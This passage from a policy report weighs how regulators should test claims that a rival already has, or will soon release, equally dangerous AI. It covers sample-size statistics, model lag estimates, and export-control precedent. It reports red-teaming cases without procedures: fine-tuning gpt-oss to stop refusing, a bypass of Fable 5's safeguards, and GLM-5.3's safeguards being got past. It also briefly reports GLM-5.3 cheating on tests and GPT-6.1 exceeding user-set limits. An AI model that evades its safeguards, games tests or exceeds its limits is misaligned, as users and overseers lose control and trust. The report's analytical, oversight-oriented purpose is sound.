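*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / *δ*²,

where *δ* is the margin. The 1.645 keeps the chance of wrongly accepting a gap as large as the margin at 5%, and the 0.842 gives truly equal models an 80% chance of passing. With a margin of 10 points, the formula gives about 310 runs for each model. A margin of 20 points needs about 80 runs, and one of 5 points about 1,240.

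Setting the margin requires a judgement about harm. If laboratory results carried over directly to real attacks, which they may not, a margin of 10 percentage points would allow up to 10 extra successes in every 100 attempts. That may be tolerable for defacing websites but not for attacks on hospitals. The regulator should also avoid the opposite mistake of treating every statistically significant difference as important. With 10,000 runs each, success rates of 51% and 49% would give a *p*-value of about 0.005, although the gap would matter little to an attacker.

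Hundreds of runs on a large cyber range would be expensive and would show only that the models were equally good on that one network. It is usually better to give both models many different tasks, with a few attempts at each, and to account for the correlation between attempts at the same task in the statistics. If even that is too expensive, the regulator can still use the confidence interval by calculating what a refusal would prevent if the gap were zero, 30 points or 60 points, and checking whether the decision changes.

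### OpenAI's comparison for gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's study, done before the release, of how dangerous an attacker could make the larger model. Because attackers can retrain an open-weight model, the researchers retrained it themselves to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, a method they call malicious fine-tuning.

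They trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests and then to do better in each field. For biology, they used tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model browse the web. For cybersecurity, they had it practise on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a system to find hidden text. They then compared the retrained model with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with open-weight models including DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

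The retrained model did worse than o3 in both fields, and OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High danger threshold in each. It raised biological capability at most slightly above that of the open-weight models. On most of the biology tests, existing open models came close to its scores without any malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI's internal safety advisory group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach the High threshold even after retraining, and Wallace and colleagues write that the results contributed to the decision to release it.

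The unequal effort makes the comparison with open models more convincing. OpenAI tried hard to make its own model dangerous but left the rival models largely unchanged. Malicious fine-tuning would probably have raised the rivals' scores too, so the study is more likely to have overstated the difference between the models than to have understated it. An applicant that retrained the rival's model and left its own alone would create the opposite bias.

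The comparison with o3 is less useful for the availability claim, because OpenAI kept o3 under its own control. Even if a closed model outperforms an open one, attackers may not already have the open model's abilities without safeguards. The comparison does show that gpt-oss was below a danger level that OpenAI had set in advance, but that is an argument about absolute risk.

Outside experts reviewed the method, but OpenAI ran the training, chose the threshold and made the decision. Once the weights were released, attackers could also apply better training methods as they appeared. A regulator that wanted to rely on such a study would need to repeat at least part of the retraining, set a margin for "slightly" and compare the result with a fixed baseline as well as the latest open models.

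### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the US government and Anthropic disagreed publicly about an availability claim. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 to selected partners. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. A person close to the company said the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to a Reuters report that the Miami Herald republished as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

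Two days later Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and hosts its models, called administration officials. Axios's *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon shared evidence that Fable 5's safeguards could be bypassed to reach parts of the underlying model that, according to Axios's sources, threatened national security. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government then gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without providing details of the threat.

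That evening Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent Anthropic a letter that imposed export controls. The company now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, even inside the United States, and this included its own employees. It faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

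Reuters and Bloomberg both saw copies of the letter. Reuters reported that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Bloomberg, in an article republished by News Times (2026), reported that Lutnick gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. So Lutnick named the danger but apparently gave no evidence that these models created it.

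#### The competing accounts

David Sacks gave the administration's side on X the next day. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he said that a partner trusted by both sides had found the bypass, and that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had refused the government's request to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks rejected the idea that a bypass giving access to a cyberweapon could be minor. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not exceed Mythos's level.

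In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic said it had seen the technique used to find a small number of minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It had also reviewed a report that it believed to be the basis of the order, and said OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and other models had the same level of capability. It added that the government had given it only verbal evidence.

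These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The official compared the whole Mythos model with other models, while Anthropic compared what the bypass had produced with what other models could produce. Mythos could be the most dangerous model available even if the bypass exposed only abilities that GPT-5.5 also had. To judge the order, an outsider would need to know whether the bypass could also have exposed Mythos's stronger abilities, and a comparison based on a few minor flaws could not show that.

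The White House may also have had a reason that neither account covered. According to Tom's Hardware, Semafor reported that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that officials had not raised this when they discussed the bypass. If that suspicion was the real reason, evidence about GPT-5.5 would have been irrelevant.

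Amazon told reporters that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it does not share those discussions. It did not confirm that it had tested Fable 5, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026).

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. She wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it. She said the researchers had tested Fable 5, Mythos and Opus on open-source code with known flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws. She told the Washington Examiner that the report discussed no new flaws in real code. She thought the models were doing ordinary defensive work that nobody could block without making them worse at repairing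 software.

Stamos organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, and SecurityWeek reported that more than 100 security experts signed it. They wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". The signatories regularly used other models for similar work, so their opinion is some evidence. But Moussouris acknowledged that they had not read the Amazon report, and Stamos told Hendrix that Mythos was probably the best model for finding flaws. Stamos also guaranteed that GLM 5.2, released that day, could do everything the government objected to in Fable 5, though he admitted that nobody had yet published an evaluation of its security abilities. He may have been right, but a regulator should not accept such a guarantee as evidence.

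Some observers suspected a political motive, because Anthropic had been disputing military uses of its models with the Pentagon since February. Sacks denied any connection. Others blamed Anthropic's own publicity. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who wrote that a government will eventually believe a company that keeps calling its own product a munition. Published test results could have helped outsiders judge both explanations.

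Four members of Congress asked for such results. In a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked the Commerce Department whether the capability was unique to one model, whether unrestricted models had it too, and whether the department had evaluated every model against the same standard. They asked for an answer by 26 June.

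#### What the tests covered

On 30 June, Anthropic published more about its own tests in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It named Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 among the less capable models that could identify the same flaws as Fable 5. It also disclosed that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which its first statement had left out. Anthropic said every model it tested could do the same, and it listed eight, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

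| What they tested | Who ran the test | Reported result | What the public accounts leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5's safeguards, before launch | Anthropic, the US government, UK AISI and private groups | Nobody found a bypass that unlocked a wide range of abilities, according to Anthropic | Detailed results and methods |
| Ways past Fable 5's safeguards, after launch | Amazon researchers, according to Anthropic | Fable 5 found several flaws and wrote one exploit | The Amazon report itself |
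| The same flaws with other models | Anthropic | Other models matched Fable 5 | Number of attempts, failures, instructions and settings |
| Fable 5's old and new safeguards | The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | "Extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic | CAISI's scores and methods |
| Mythos against other models | Unclear | No other model surpassed Mythos's level, according to an official | Which models and which tests |

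Anthropic's results are good evidence for a narrow claim. If even a small, older model can write the same exploit, the exploit was easy, and the Amazon report did not show that Fable 5 exposed anything special. But five of the eight models listed are Anthropic's own, and a regulator that could withdraw those too has no reason to count them as a rival's supply. The relevant evidence comes from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7. Without the number of attempts, outsiders can't tell whether those three models succeeded every time or once in twenty.

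The results do not show that Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 are equally capable, because the tasks were too easy to separate the models and at least some of the flaws were already public. Kahn later wrote that the bypass, as Moussouris described it, did not unlock Mythos's most potent ability, which is to find several flaws and combine them into an attack without human help. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws more effectively than any other model, so by its account, the claim that a rival's model already does the same would be false for Mythos 5 as a whole.

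The public evidence on safeguards favours Anthropic, although it comes mostly from people who opposed the order. Stamos said that GPT-5.5 would do the work in question without refusing, and that it had no classifier like Fable 5's to stop it. GPT-5.5 was also open to the public. So Anthropic's availability claim was probably true for the abilities in the Amazon report. The government may have had secret evidence of something worse, but it did not publish any.

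#### How the controls ended

The government lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June it allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign employees. Lutnick wrote that the Commerce Department had evaluated "diversion risks", the risk that the model would reach the wrong users (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that the list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 was still subject to the controls. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 27 June that the Pentagon and the National Security Agency had not yet cleared it, although other agencies had.

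So the model with fewer safeguards came back before the safer one. This makes sense if the government was worried mainly about who could use the models, since it had approved every organisation that received Mythos 5.

On 30 June the government lifted the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Lutnick's letter gave three conditions. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for its current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

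Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests, especially in routine programming, and Fable 5 sends those to Opus 4.8. If other public models could do the same work, the change made that work less convenient for Fable 5's honest users and did little to stop attackers.

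None of the reported conditions depended on what rivals' models could do. The government appears to have settled the dispute without publicly accepting or rejecting the claim that a rival's model could already do the same, so the case sets no standard of proof for the next applicant.

Anthropic has proposed a draft framework for rating bypasses of AI safeguards, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a bypass on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily an attacker could use it and how easily someone could find it. A bypass would score low on the first measure if weaker public models could already do the same. The developer whose safeguards had failed would often be the one making this availability claim. A regulator that adopted the framework would need to set the tasks and the margin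 for comparing models itself, and require developers to hand over every attempt, including those in which the rival's model failed.

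## Testing the claim that a rival will soon release the same

An applicant that says a rival will soon release the same AI is making three forecasts:

- the rival will be able to build a model with the same dangerous capability by a certain date;
- it will release that model to the same kinds of user, with safeguards no better than the applicant's;
- it will do so even if the regulator refuses the applicant.

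The claim is true only if three things are true, so their probabilities multiply. Suppose the rival has a 90% chance of building the model within a year, an 80% chance of releasing it if it does, and a 90% chance of going ahead even after a refusal. The claim then has only about a 65% chance of being true, although each part seems likely on its own.

The first forecast is the easiest to support, because most public information about AI companies concerns what their models can do. The other two depend on what the rival's managers decide. Those managers may fear lawsuits, lack the computers to serve the public, or be waiting for another company to release first, in which case the applicant's release would bring about the rival's.

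A general argument that technology spreads cannot replace a dated forecast. Elly Rostoum, writing for the policy institute CEPA, argues that every major offensive capability has spread from a few actors to many, and she sees little reason to think AI that finds software flaws will be different. She may be right, but the pattern doesn't show how soon this will happen, and the value of a refusal depends on that timing.

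### Ranking the evidence

The best evidence is a model that the rival has already built and the regulator can test. On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would publish the weights in about two weeks, according to CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*. An applicant making a forecast claim the next day could have pointed to a working model and an approximate release date. The regulator would still have needed to run its own tests, because the only scores came from Z.ai, and to check how the model reached its answers. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes later tests by the company Irregular in which GLM-5.3 broke its instructions.

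Confidential disclosures are the next source of evidence. A regulator can ask a rival what it is training, when it expects to finish and whom it plans to serve. A government that reviews models before launch may already know that a rival's model is weeks from release. But a foreign rival may not answer, and any rival can change its plans.

A dated public announcement is weaker evidence, because the regulator cannot see what the company based it on. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 roughly when it said it would. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026, but Reuters reported in September that the company had shelved it after internal safety tests.

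Computing power is relevant mainly to the first forecast, and it is a poor guide even to that. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with less than a tenth of the computation OpenAI used for GPT-5. Epoch marks its GPT-5 figure as speculative, so the true ratio could be quite different. Kimi K2.5 still came within two points of GPT-5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, less than six months after GPT-5's release. CNA reports that Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and improved it with further training on longer and more varied tasks. A regulator that watched only for huge new training runs might have missed the new model.

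Past lags show how long rivals have usually taken, but not what a particular rival plans to do. Expert forecasts rank last unless the experts know something beyond those lags. In June 2026 Andrew Strait, a senior official at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), said that open models might be only five to seven months behind the leaders, as Figueiredo (2026) reports in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*. His estimate falls within the four-to-eight-month range in AISI's own *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published the previous December, so a regulator should not count the two as independent evidence.

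### How far behind rivals have been

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May. For each day in that period, its researchers took the best open-weight model available, found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better, and counted the days since then.

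The test for "not significantly better" is generous. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and an open model passed if it came out ahead in at least 5% of them. If Epoch had required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag would have been six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch's trend figures, so 8 points is about seven months of progress.

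AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured the lag in hacking ability in July 2026. Testers gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. The testers also had the models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step job that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in that attack as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

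AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. It treats the network result as weaker evidence because the test used only a few networks, none with active defenders. The testers also did not tune the open models, so they probably underestimated them slightly.

Closed rivals can catch up much sooner. In Epoch AI's May 2026 data, GPT-5 led the index for 103 days before Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed it. OpenAI regained the lead 23 days later with GPT-5.2. After another 56 days, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 beat that score, but OpenAI released a slightly better model the same day. Google took the lead 14 days later, and OpenAI took it back after 14 more. Some of these changes may be noise, since GPT-5.2 beat Gemini 3 Pro by only 0.3 points and the uncertainty in each score is much larger. No other company had matched OpenAI's 5 March score by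 28 May, 84 days later.

The measured lag also depends on who does the testing and what they test. The US government's testers at CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as a closed model from six months earlier, but at hacking it matched one from only four months earlier. Signal and Syntax, a news site, reports that CAISI put DeepSeek V4-Pro about eight months behind across several fields. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a longer lag for GLM-5.3 than AISI gave for GLM-5.2 on short tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a separate lag for a test of assembling furniture from photographs.

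| Tester and date | What the tester compared | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Many benchmarks | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| CAISI, through Signal and Syntax, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro, several fields | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, short tasks | 4 to 5 months |
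| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, simulated network | Almost 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Public benchmarks probably make open models' lag look too short. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. Epoch suggests that open-weight developers may tune their models more aggressively to the public tests. Private tests may overstate the gap, because the people who run them often use outside hosting companies, which may serve a degraded version of an open model.

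### Turning a lag into a probability

To decide on a delay of a month or a year, a regulator needs the chance that a rival arrives within that time. The simplest method assumes a constant arrival rate, as Commey's model of substitutes does. If the median wait is *m* months, the chance of arrival within *t* months is

1 − 2^(−*t*/*m*).

If the median lag before a rival's release is 4 months, the chance of that release within 2 months is 1 − 2^(−0.5), or 29%. Within 12 months it is 1 − 2^(−3), or 87.5%. The same lag therefore strongly supports an applicant's case against a one-year refusal but gives little support against a short delay.

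| Median wait | Within 1 month | Within 2 months | Within 6 months | Within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 16% | 29% | 65% | 87.5% |
| 8 months | 8% | 16% | 41% | 65% |
| 12 months | 6% | 11% | 29% | 50% |

If the lag measures only when a rival can build the model, the regulator still has to allow for the other two forecasts. With the 80% and 90% from the opening example, the chance that the claim comes true falls from 87.5% to 63% within a year, and from 16% to 11% within a month.

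The regulator should also check whether the average is a mean or a median. Epoch's four months is a mean, and under a constant rate the mean wait is longer than the median. If four months were the mean wait, the chance of arrival would be 39% within 2 months and 95% within 12 months. But Epoch averaged the gap on each day instead of the time developers took to catch up, so neither calculation follows directly from its figure.

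These lags also measure the time until the first open-weight developer caught up. An applicant that names one rival needs evidence about that rival, because it will usually take longer than the fastest of the group. If three independent rivals each have a median wait of 12 months, the median wait for the first of them is only 4 months.

A constant rate is rarely realistic. A developer that has not started training is very unlikely to release a model next week, whereas one that has finished and is running safety tests could release any day. Under a constant rate, the chance of a rival release in the next two months would still be 29% after four months without one. But that wait could mean that the rival is nearly ready, or that the capability is harder to reproduce than anyone expected. The regulator should replace the formula with specific evidence as soon as it has any.

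### Why an average may not fit one capability

A model is usually considered for this argument because it has a dangerous ability that earlier models lacked, and average scores on ordinary benchmarks may be a poor guide to how soon rivals will match that ability. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, came close to the best American models overall but was far behind at turning flaws in the Chrome browser into attacks. In CAISI's testing, it scored 32% on ExploitBench, which measures that skill, while the leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

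Lags can also shrink quickly. AISI warned in July that its result did not predict whether open models would reproduce the recent jumps in hacking ability seen in Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Within weeks, Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 fully hijacked 4 of 100 programs on a separate Anthropic test, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 hijacked none. An applicant would have underestimated the next open model by relying on Kimi K3, and might have overestimated it by relying on Z.ai's announcement.

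A lag also measures the age of the model that rivals have just matched, but the applicant needs to know how long it will take someone to match the newest one. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated that GLM-5.2, with a score of 51, matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. Nobody could yet know how long open developers would take to reach 60, and an applicant with the best model in the world always faces the same uncertainty.

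Past waits for a comparable rival model have varied a lot. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that open developers took more than a year to match GPT-4. DeepSeek-R1 followed OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, after only four months, but did not fully catch up with it. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the tasks that customers pay for. If attackers need the same reliability as paying customers, a rival's model may match a benchmark score before it is equally useful to them.

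A regulator should therefore prefer the lag estimate for the specific capability in dispute, even if it is based on fewer models. AISI's figures for hacking are more useful than Epoch's overall average in a dispute about hacking, but AISI cautions against applying them to anything else. A regulator would need a separate estimate for biological weapons.

### What happened when developers held back

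The best-known early case is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI published only a small version at first, because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam. It then released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model in November. In August, two researchers, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had already published their own version of the full-sized model, trained with about $50,000 of computing time. They justified this partly with the competitor claim, saying that others could do the same. OpenAI's restraint had delayed a public equivalent by about six months. The delay may have prevented little harm, since OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

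Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and how soon a rival matched it depends on what counts as a match. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public the same month. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI found that GPT-5.5 was the second model, after Mythos Preview, to complete one of AISI's simulated network attacks. In June the Chinese company 360 claimed that its system had matched Mythos, though CNA notes that nobody had independently verified this.

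The first plausible open-weight equivalent came in August, less than five months after the announcement. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Kumari reports that GLM-5.3 built complete attacks on Chrome's code in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Fasano and colleagues also got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests.

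Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so its view is not neutral. Epoch AI offers some independent support. It found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received the fixes, at about $1,000 per attack. But Barry's lag of six to seven months, counted back from August, would put GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 was also well behind the later Mythos 5 at building attacks.

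The months of restricted access were useful. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Those flaws still had to be repaired, and some partners would have found flaws with other models. But if the regulator had allowed everyone to use Mythos Preview in April because an open equivalent was coming, attackers would have had it during those months too.

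It is too early to say when a rival has matched OpenAI's shelved GPT-6.1 Astra or the Muse model that Meta delayed. Outsiders would need test results for both models to judge that. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in September 2026 that Meta's delay was due to safety and security concerns. GPT-6.1 also differs from Mythos Preview, because OpenAI's tests showed that GPT-6.1 did not reliably stay within the limits its users had set. A rival could build an equally capable model without that defect.

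Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it worked on safeguards, which is another reason not to treat a rival's release as inevitable. According to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI said they knew of no Chinese developer that had previously cited safety publicly as the reason for delaying a release of weights. The delay was short and the safeguards proved easy to bypass, but a developer that can choose to delay a release could also choose a longer delay.

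Cases like these are a biased sample. The public hears about a withheld model only if the developer announces it or someone leaks it, and the announcement may attract imitators. A model that no rival ever matched would also be hard to recognise, because a rival might still match it later. If researchers average the wait only over cases where a rival did arrive, they leave out the longest waits and get an average that is too short.

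Broader records have a similar gap. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Relative to the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of them in the EU and 7% in the UK, mostly because of regulation, especially data protection law. The figures suggest that a large developer that launches a model in one rich market usually launches it in the others. But they cover only models released somewhere, so they cannot show how often companies build a model and never release it.

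### How a release speeds up rivals

The third forecast assumes that the rival will release its AI on the same date whatever the regulator decides. But the applicant's release may help the rival catch up.

One way is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on another model's answers. A White House memorandum of April 2026 said that models made by unauthorised distillation do not match the original's full performance but can seem comparable on selected tests at a fraction of the cost. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that distilled models no longer consistently fall short, citing the hacking ability of Z.ai's GLM-5.1. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so badly at building attacks. That would make sense if the models Moonshot learned from refused to write attacks, leaving few examples to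 copy. If so, strong safeguards against criminal use also slow down rivals who rely on distillation.

A release helps rivals most when the developer publishes the weights, because they can build directly on the model. A monitored public service still lets rivals collect the model's answers, though the developer can look for suspicious accounts and close them. Limiting access to a few vetted partners gives rivals much less to work with.

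A developer can also speed up rivals by showing that something is possible. Once rivals know that a model can find and exploit flaws without human help, they can invest in the same ability with less fear of wasting their money. Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to Anthropic's restricted access to Mythos, but this does not prove that Z.ai started work because of Mythos. Announcing an ability is enough to show rivals that it is possible, even without releasing the model. If the applicant has already published its results, a refusal cannot keep them secret.

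All the lags above come from a period when leading developers usually released their models, so rivals could study those models, copy their answers and see which products sold. After a refusal, rivals would have less to copy, so the wait would probably be longer than the historical average. An applicant that uses that average to predict the wait after a refusal is assuming that imitation makes no difference.

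The effect on the decision can be large. In the earlier example where the rival was certain to arrive after 6 months, a refusal prevented 35% of the attacks over two years. If the refusal also delayed the rival until month 9, it would prevent 46%. A refusal could instead bring the rival's release forward if customers whom the applicant could not serve gave the rival a reason to hurry. None of the lag estimates separates these effects, so the regulator should ask the applicant for two estimates of the rival's arrival date, one assuming approval and one assuming refusal.

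### Making forecasts that someone can check

Forecasts are often too vague to score. In June 2026, *Why we have six months to regulate the AI*, from the Brussels think tank CEPS, described a pessimistic scenario in which an open model equivalent to Mythos appeared within 18 months. Such a model appeared in less than four months if Anthropic's assessment of GLM-5.3 is right, but none had appeared by the end of September if equivalence means matching Mythos 5's ability to build attacks. CEPS also gave no probability, so even an agreed result would not show whether its forecast was good.

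A regulator can require something more precise. For example, an applicant might state a 70% chance that, by 31 March 2027, a developer other than itself will have published the weights of a model that completes at least half the runs on a named AISI network. Any such claim should specify:

- which rivals count;
- the test, the passing score and who will run it;
- the stage of release and the safeguards;
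- the deadline;
- the probability if the regulator approves and the probability if it refuses.

Only one of those last two probabilities can be scored, because the regulator cannot both approve and refuse. The forecast for a refusal matters most to the applicant's argument, but it cannot be checked if the regulator approves. The regulator will therefore learn most about such forecasts from the cases it refuses or delays.

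A common way to score a forecast is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the stated probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose the true chance that the rival arrives by the deadline is 60%. An applicant that says 60% will score 0.16 if the rival arrives and 0.36 if it does not, for an average of 0.24. One that exaggerates and says 90% will score 0.01 or 0.81, for an average of 0.33, so the honest applicant will do better over many forecasts.

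One result proves little, because a forecast of 90% should fail one time in ten. But if only six of an applicant's ten forecasts at 90% come true, the regulator has good reason to distrust the next one. If each forecast really had a 90% chance of coming true and the outcomes were independent, six or fewer would come true only about 1% of the time.

An applicant may care much more about winning one approval than about its forecasting score, so a poor score should have consequences. The regulator can give less weight to future claims from applicants whose past forecasts scored poorly. It can also ask independent forecasters the same questions. If forecasts contain a rival's secrets, the regulator can keep them sealed until the deadline, then publish them with the results.

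The deadline also gives the regulator a date to review a refusal. If the rival's model arrives early and passes the named test, the applicant can ask for a new decision at once. If no such model has arrived by the deadline, the applicant has to explain why its next forecast should be more reliable.

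## How other fields of regulation test similar claims

Exporters, mining companies and merging firms have argued that refusing them permission would achieve nothing because the harm would happen anyway. Officials and courts have had decades to work out what proof to ask for. Governments that discover software flaws face the related question of whether someone else will find the same flaws, and researchers have tried to answer it with data.

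### Export control: foreign availability

The US government requires a licence to export some goods, software and technology that could help a foreign military. An exporter may object that the military can buy the same thing from another country, so the control costs American companies sales and protects nobody. The Commerce Department has a written procedure for testing this objection, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, which is Part 768 of the US export regulations. It covers only controls imposed for national security. The claim must satisfy four criteria:

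- **Available in fact.** The foreign country makes the item itself or can get it from a third country.
- **Non-US source.** The supplier is outside US jurisdiction.
- **Sufficient quantity.** There is enough of the item to make the US control ineffective. For a country on the government's list of controlled countries, that means enough to meet its military needs, so that American exports would add nothing significant.
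- **Comparable quality.** The foreign item is like the American one in function, technological approach, performance, ease of maintenance and service life, and in any other attribute relevant to the purpose of the control.

The second criterion would have weakened Anthropic's argument in June 2026, when the government used export controls against Fable 5. Anthropic pointed to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but OpenAI is an American company, so the government could have restricted that model too. Of the rival models Anthropic named, only Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, would have counted.

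The exporter starts by submitting evidence, such as sales receipts, shipping documents, a sample of the foreign product and an independent laboratory's comparison. The bureau warns that no single item is usually enough. If the submission is credible, the bureau announces an assessment and gathers its own evidence from sources including the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. The commerce secretary must decide within four months.

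A company that has been refused a licence can ask for a narrower assessment within 90 days. If it wins, it may export only the items and quantities on its application, and only to the countries named there. The secretary will not approve the export if it would itself make the control ineffective. The rule also bars companies from using this procedure to dismantle a control little by little. The drifting baseline for AI models poses the same problem.

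Even when the claim is true, the president can keep the control in place if removing it would harm national security. This override lasts six months, during which the government must negotiate with the supplier's government to end the foreign supply. The president can extend it by up to twelve months if the talks are making progress. After that, the bureau may keep the control only to the extent that the talks have succeeded.

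In one use of this procedure, SEMI, a trade association, argued that export controls on plasma etchers, machines that carve circuits into silicon, were pointless because a Shanghai company called AMEC made comparable ones. In February 2015 the Commerce Department agreed that the machines were available in China and lifted the control. That finding applied to one kind of machine at one time, and it did not stop the department from imposing new controls on some advanced etching equipment in October 2023.

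Companies seldom use the procedure. In *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request*, a notice about the procedure's paperwork, bureau officials expected two respondents, who would need an average of 255 hours each. The rules also look neglected, since their list of controlled countries still includes Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which have been American allies since 2004.

### Coal and oil left in the ground

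Governments deciding whether to approve mines and oil wells often hear that a refusal would not reduce greenhouse gas emissions, because other producers would replace any fuel left in the ground. In the United States, the agencies themselves have usually made this argument. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires them to compare a project's effects with those of taking no action, and an agency that assumes full replacement will find no difference in emissions.

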